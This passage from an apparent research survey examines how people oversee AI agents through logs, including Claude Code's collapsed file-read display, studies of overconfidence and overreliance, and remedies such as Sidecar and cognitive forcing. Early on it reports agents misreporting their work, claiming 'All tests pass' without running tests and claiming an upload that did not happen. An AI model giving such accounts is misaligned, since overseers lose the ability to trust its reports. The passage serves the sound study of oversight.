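Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often reports claim things that the log doesn't support. They had a model judge the claims that the simple rules couldn't match, and then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand:

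| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand check: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand check: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The human and the model agreed on only 55 of the 99 claims. Given how often each answered "supported", they would have agreed on about 45 by chance, and kappa was 0.185. In most of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the human rejected.

Together, the rules and the model classed 35.3 percent of claims as unsupported, but the researchers draw no conclusions from this figure. The true share is probably higher, because the model accepted claims too readily. The hand check can't give a better estimate, because it covered only claims that the rules couldn't match and deliberately sampled from each kind of verdict. The model's leniency also affects the omission figure, because the model helped match claims to actions. The researchers argue that this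 makes the figure too low, if anything, but counting one action per claim raises it.

In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any tests. In another, it said it had uploaded its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no upload. A developer who takes passing tests as proof of correct code should therefore look at the test output. At least one of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed asked the agent to show its test results.

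### Why some developers wanted the file names back

Hardly anyone interviewed reads the details, but hiding them may still be unsafe. The programmers who objected to Claude Code's condensed output had been using those details. Anthropic says the tool was collapsing file reads and searches into groups by January 27, 2026. Users saw lines such as "Read 3 files" without the file names.

In the Hacker News discussion, one chief technology officer explained that a large company's code may use a word like "payment" in several unrelated parts. The officer wanted to see which files the agent opened in the first few seconds, to check that it was looking in the right place, and then moved on to another task. Those few file names were enough, and the officer didn't want to read the whole log.

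A screen-reader user had a different problem, because a screen reader speaks every line in order and doesn't let the user skip unneeded text the way a sighted person can. This user said the new default revealed too little and verbose mode, the more detailed setting, produced far too much. The old display with file names had been the usable middle ground. An expandable log can be a poor compromise for someone who can't glance at a step after opening it.

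bcherny, who introduced himself there as Boris from the Claude Code team, said that colleagues had used the new display for over a month before its release and that most users preferred it. He conceded that it had "missed the mark for a subset of our users", and changed verbose mode to show file paths without the agent's reasoning. On February 17, Anthropic also began showing the current file or search pattern below the collapsed line while the agent was working. That helps someone who is watching, but not someone who comes back after the run.

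Neither side offered evidence about errors, and users may prefer a display that makes them miss more faults. In another post, bcherny wrote that Claude Code hides the agent's reasoning "since most people don't look at it". Even if that is true, rarely read details can be valuable if people check them when something seems wrong.

### Why observation can't settle the cause

Observing real sessions can show whether people open the log at all, which an experiment that gives everyone a log can't. Whether they open it could matter more than the log's format. Suppose a developer opens the log in 10 of 100 faulty runs and finds the fault in 6 of those 10. If a better format raised that to 9 of 10, the developer would find three more faults. If a different display led the developer to open 20 logs, with the original success rate, they would find six more.

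It is much harder to learn from observation why someone caught or missed a fault. The SWE-chat collection has grown to almost 18,000 sessions, and Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and objected to its work in another 45.7 percent. Developers clearly notice many problems, but we can't always tell from their objections whether they saw them in the log, in the code or when they ran the program. The developers also chose to have their sessions recorded in public repositories, so they may be more careful than most.

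Behavior that looks like trust can have more than one explanation. When agents wrote nearly all the code in a session, 65 percent of their lines survived into the final version, compared with 56 percent when people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's code may have been better suited to the task, or that people may have checked it less.

Comparing developers who open the details of a log with those who don't would have the same problem. People who open them may be more careful by nature or may already suspect a fault, so if they found more faults, the display might not be the reason. Comparing the same users before and after Claude Code hid the file names wouldn't solve this either. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, on February 5, so if users interrupted the agent less often that month, it might have been because the agent was making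 fewer mistakes.

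## Why confidence can rise when detection does not

In the controlled study of Magentic-UI, people using the new interface were more confident when they missed errors. Confidence also rose with AgentTrace and with the layers of DiLLS. None of these experiments were designed to explain the rise, but there are five plausible causes, and several could apply at once.

Much of the relevant evidence comes from studies done between 2018 and 2021 on how people respond when an AI system explains a single recommendation. Those systems were far weaker than today's agents, and they gave advice instead of carrying out tasks. But two of the studies had more than a thousand participants each, while most experiments on agent logs have had fewer than twenty.

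### A process that looks right

A reader who can't tell whether an answer is right may judge the process instead, as half the participants did at least once when reading summaries of Magentic-UI's runs. A process tends to look right unless the reader can think of another one, and people find that hard. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed data analyses to 48 people with some knowledge of statistics and asked what they would try next. Only six named a specific alternative, such as a different statistical model. One participant wanted to try another approach but felt too "rusty" to say which.

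To test this cause, researchers could write two accounts of each run, with the same answer and the same evidence. In one the agent works straight through, and in the other it backtracks and repeats a search. Half the answers should be wrong. If people are more confident in the straightforward accounts whether or not the answer is right, they are judging by the process. Both accounts should be equally long and easy to read, or the test would also measure the effect of readability.

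### Evidence that reassures people who don't read it

Links, quotations and green check marks may reassure people who never check the evidence behind them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied a similar question with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants recommended an answer and stated its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported the recommendation.

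The AI's explanations didn't make people more accurate overall. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89 percent without explanations and 88 percent with them (p = 0.24). But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer were more willing to agree with the AI, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

Unchanged average accuracy can hide a large loss in error detection. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the other eight. The book reviews were an exception, because explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less.

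The participants could read every review in full, and they learned after each answer whether they were right. Someone reading an agent's log often has neither advantage, so explanations might mislead them more.

Researchers could test this cause by keeping the check marks and links but pointing some links to irrelevant screenshots. If readers stay just as confident, their confidence comes from the presence of evidence rather than its content. Another group could see plain bullets instead of the green checks, to measure how much the checks add to readers' confidence.

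### Checking only where the display points

Links and highlights help people navigate a long run, but they may make a partial check feel complete. If Sam follows all three links an interface shows him, he may feel he has checked the run, even though none of them led to the blind copy. No published experiment appears to have isolated this effect. There is better evidence that a display can draw people's attention away from something unusual.

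*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people could see the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom.

The model's worst mistake was predicting far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula made this mistake easy to explain, because it added more than a million dollars for the bathrooms alone. Yet people who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The result held in a second experiment with lower prices (p < 0.001).

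The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In another experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a message that the combination was unusual. Those participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

These participants had the number of bathrooms in front of them the whole time. In an expandable log, the second email address may be inside a closed step, where it is even easier to miss. Software also couldn't flag the address as unexpected without knowing whom Sam meant to write to.

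Researchers could test whether navigation aids create a false sense of completeness by putting links on a random half of the steps, with faults equally common in linked and unlinked steps. They would record which steps people opened and then ask them what share of the run they had checked. If the links create this false sense, people who follow them all will overestimate that share and feel confident about the run even when the fault is in an unlinked step.

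### Easy reading that feels like understanding

Three short labels are easier to read than twelve commands, and people may mistake that ease for knowledge of what the agent did. The evidence for this explanation is weak.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows that people's ratings of a display can be misleading. Participants judged whether the fat content of 24 plates of food was above a certain level, with advice from a simulated AI that was right three quarters of the time. Sixty-five people saw two kinds of explanation, one listing the ingredients the AI had recognized and the other showing four plates it had identified as similar.

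| | List of ingredients | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63 percent preferred that version. But they were much worse at overruling the AI's mistakes when they used it (p = 0.01). A designer who chose between the two versions by asking users would have picked the one that left more mistakes uncorrected.

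Ease of reading doesn't explain this result well. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions and rated the list of ingredients as slightly more demanding than the similar plates. The apartment experiments also give little support for this explanation. In the first, people were 0.25 points more confident on a 5-point scale in a simple model with a visible formula than in a complex black box. In the second, the difference was not significant (p = 0.303).

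A direct test would keep the actions and the meaning of the labels the same but make one version harder to read. If people are less confident in the harder version but find just as many faults, ease of reading was inflating their confidence. If they are less confident but find more faults, they may have read more carefully, so the researchers should also record reading time.

### The same mistake repeated in several places

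If an agent's label, summary and check mark all repeat the same mistake, a reader may count them as three separate pieces of evidence.

Independent statements can justify much more confidence than repeated ones. Suppose half of all runs are right, and an agent says its answer is correct in 95 percent of right runs and 60 percent of wrong ones. One such statement should raise the reader's estimate that the run is right from 50 to 61 percent. Three independent, equally reliable statements would raise it to 80 percent, but if the second and third only repeat the first, it should stay at 61 percent.

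Mitchell and colleagues point to research showing that agents' stated reasoning may not reflect what drove their actions. Having someone else write the explanations may not be enough. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the AI's highlights on the reviews with ones a person chose, accuracy didn't improve significantly. That person picked the most convincing passages for an answer, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't check the AI's recommendation.

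Researchers could keep the layout the same and compare labels written by the agent, by a second model that had read only the agent's reasoning, and by a person who had seen only the raw log. If people are falsely confident with the first two sets but not with the third, the likely cause is that the first two repeat the agent's own account of what it did.

### Showing the choices an agent made unasked

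One remedy is to point out decisions that the agent made without the user. If Sam's agent had to tell him "I chose to copy in a second recipient", he would find out without having to open the step. Two studies from 2026 tested displays of this kind.

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto built Sidecar, a panel beside an agent's chat that runs while the agent works. It is designed to list decisions that the user's request left open. For a potluck-planning app, for example, the agent might have chosen a formula for the number of dishes. Sidecar also suggests new ideas and lets the user chat about the work without interrupting the agent.

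Sixteen people at a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web tools. These are their median ratings out of 7:

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed choices they hadn't asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |
| Considered new alternatives | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
| Felt involved in the AI's work | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.005 |
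| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| Effort | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.032 |
| Frustration | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.877 |

After correction for the survey's 11 questions, the increase in mental demand is significant but the increase in effort is not. People also spent less of their waiting time in other browser tabs (13 percent compared with 35 percent), although the waits were about equally long.

The most important result for oversight is that people noticed choices the agent made without being asked, but it is also one of the least certain. The study didn't measure how often people deferred to the agent or whether they caught its errors. Six participants described discovering unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, and one interrupted it for that reason. The panel's usefulness also depends on which decisions it lists. A designer who didn't write code had no use for cards about algorithms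 but wanted to know where the agent got its spacing and fonts.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, at the University of Washington, did measure deference. Their 48 participants read analyses of two questions, whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and how size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. Reasonable analyses of either dataset can give opposite answers, depending on choices such as which other factors to include. For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each. They gave their own estimate before and after, and the researchers calculated how far it had moved:

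```
weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (result shown − first estimate)
```

Someone who starts with an estimate of 0, sees a result of 2 and ends at 1 has given that result a weight of 0.5. When people saw several analyses, the weight they gave to an extreme result was 0.28 lower (interval from 0.15 to 0.41), a large effect. Their final estimates were also closer to the middle of the possible results.

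The extra effort was moderate. People spent 138 seconds longer reading, and on a 9-point scale they rated the material 0.67 points more complex and its presentation 0.41 points more burdensome. Nine analyses reduced deference only slightly more than three did, and that difference could easily be due to chance, so a few analyses may be enough.

The display changed what people believed much more than how sure they were. The range of answers they considered plausible widened by only 2 percent of the scale, and the interval around that estimate includes zero. This is surprising because they had just seen reasonable analyses that contradicted each other.

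The single analysis was deliberately extreme, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a typical result. People also wrote the alternatives, and an agent writing them might miss some. The method suits choices among reasonable options, such as whether a family counts as local residents when the agent looks up museum prices. It would reveal Sam's blind copy only if the software identified adding a recipient as a choice.

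### Making people judge first

Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which interrupts people before they accept an AI's answer, often by having them make their own judgement first. In an early experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after choosing their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

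The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with immediate explanations but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy mental effort, so forcing may do least for the users who are least inclined to check.

Judging first may also have helped in the apartment study. In its third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had a thousand people estimate every price before they saw the model. This time, people who could see the formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who couldn't. But participants could still see their first estimate when they gave their final one, which may have anchored them to a more sensible price.

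Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on something closer to an agent's log in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). They had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before seeing the AI's draft. Some answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if a key step changed, and some answered both kinds. A control group answered none.

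Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental load. Asking both these and what-if questions was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so here too their opinions didn't match what worked best.

Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies of 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

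That suggests keeping the prompt small. Before Sam opens the log, the interface could ask who should receive the invoice and then show his answer next to the actual recipients. He would write "Dana" and see two addresses. This takes a few seconds and doesn't require him to read any commands, but it works only if the designers ask about the right thing, since a question about file names wouldn't reveal the blind copy.

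### When more confidence is justified

Higher confidence is reasonable if a display also makes people more accurate. In the experiment with plates of food, Buçinca and colleagues found that explanations raised trust in the AI from 3.17 to 3.56 and overall accuracy from 68 to 74 percent, so some of the extra trust was justified.

The hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F and the share p of runs that are faulty determine how much confidence is justified. When a reader accepts a run, the chance that it is sound is

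```
(1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]
```

Suppose half the runs are faulty and readers wrongly flag 10 percent of the sound ones. If a new display raises the share of faulty runs they catch from 60 to 80 percent, the chance that an accepted run is sound rises from 69 to 82 percent, and readers' confidence should rise with it. If the new display only eliminates false alarms, that chance rises to just 71 percent. The controlled study of Magentic-UI resembles this second case, since the share of accepted outputs that were right rose from about 67 to 69 percent.

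The justified increase is much smaller when faults are rare. If one run in twenty is faulty, the same improvement in the hit rate raises the chance from 98 to 99 percent. Someone who feels almost certain about an ordinary run may therefore be well calibrated on average but unable to tell which run is faulty.

Here are invented results for an old display and two possible replacements, with half the runs faulty:

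| | Old display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Accepted runs that are sound | 69% | 82% | 69% |
| Average confidence in accepted runs | 69% | 82% | 82% |
| Confidence in accepted sound runs | 75% | 87% | 83% |
| Confidence in accepted faulty runs | 56% | 59% | 80% |

Both replacements raise average confidence by 13 points, but the increase is justified only for Display A. Its readers catch more faults, their confidence matches the share of accepted runs that are sound, and they remain doubtful about most of the faulty runs they accept. Readers of Display B catch no more faults than before and are almost as confident in the faulty runs they accept as in the sound ones.
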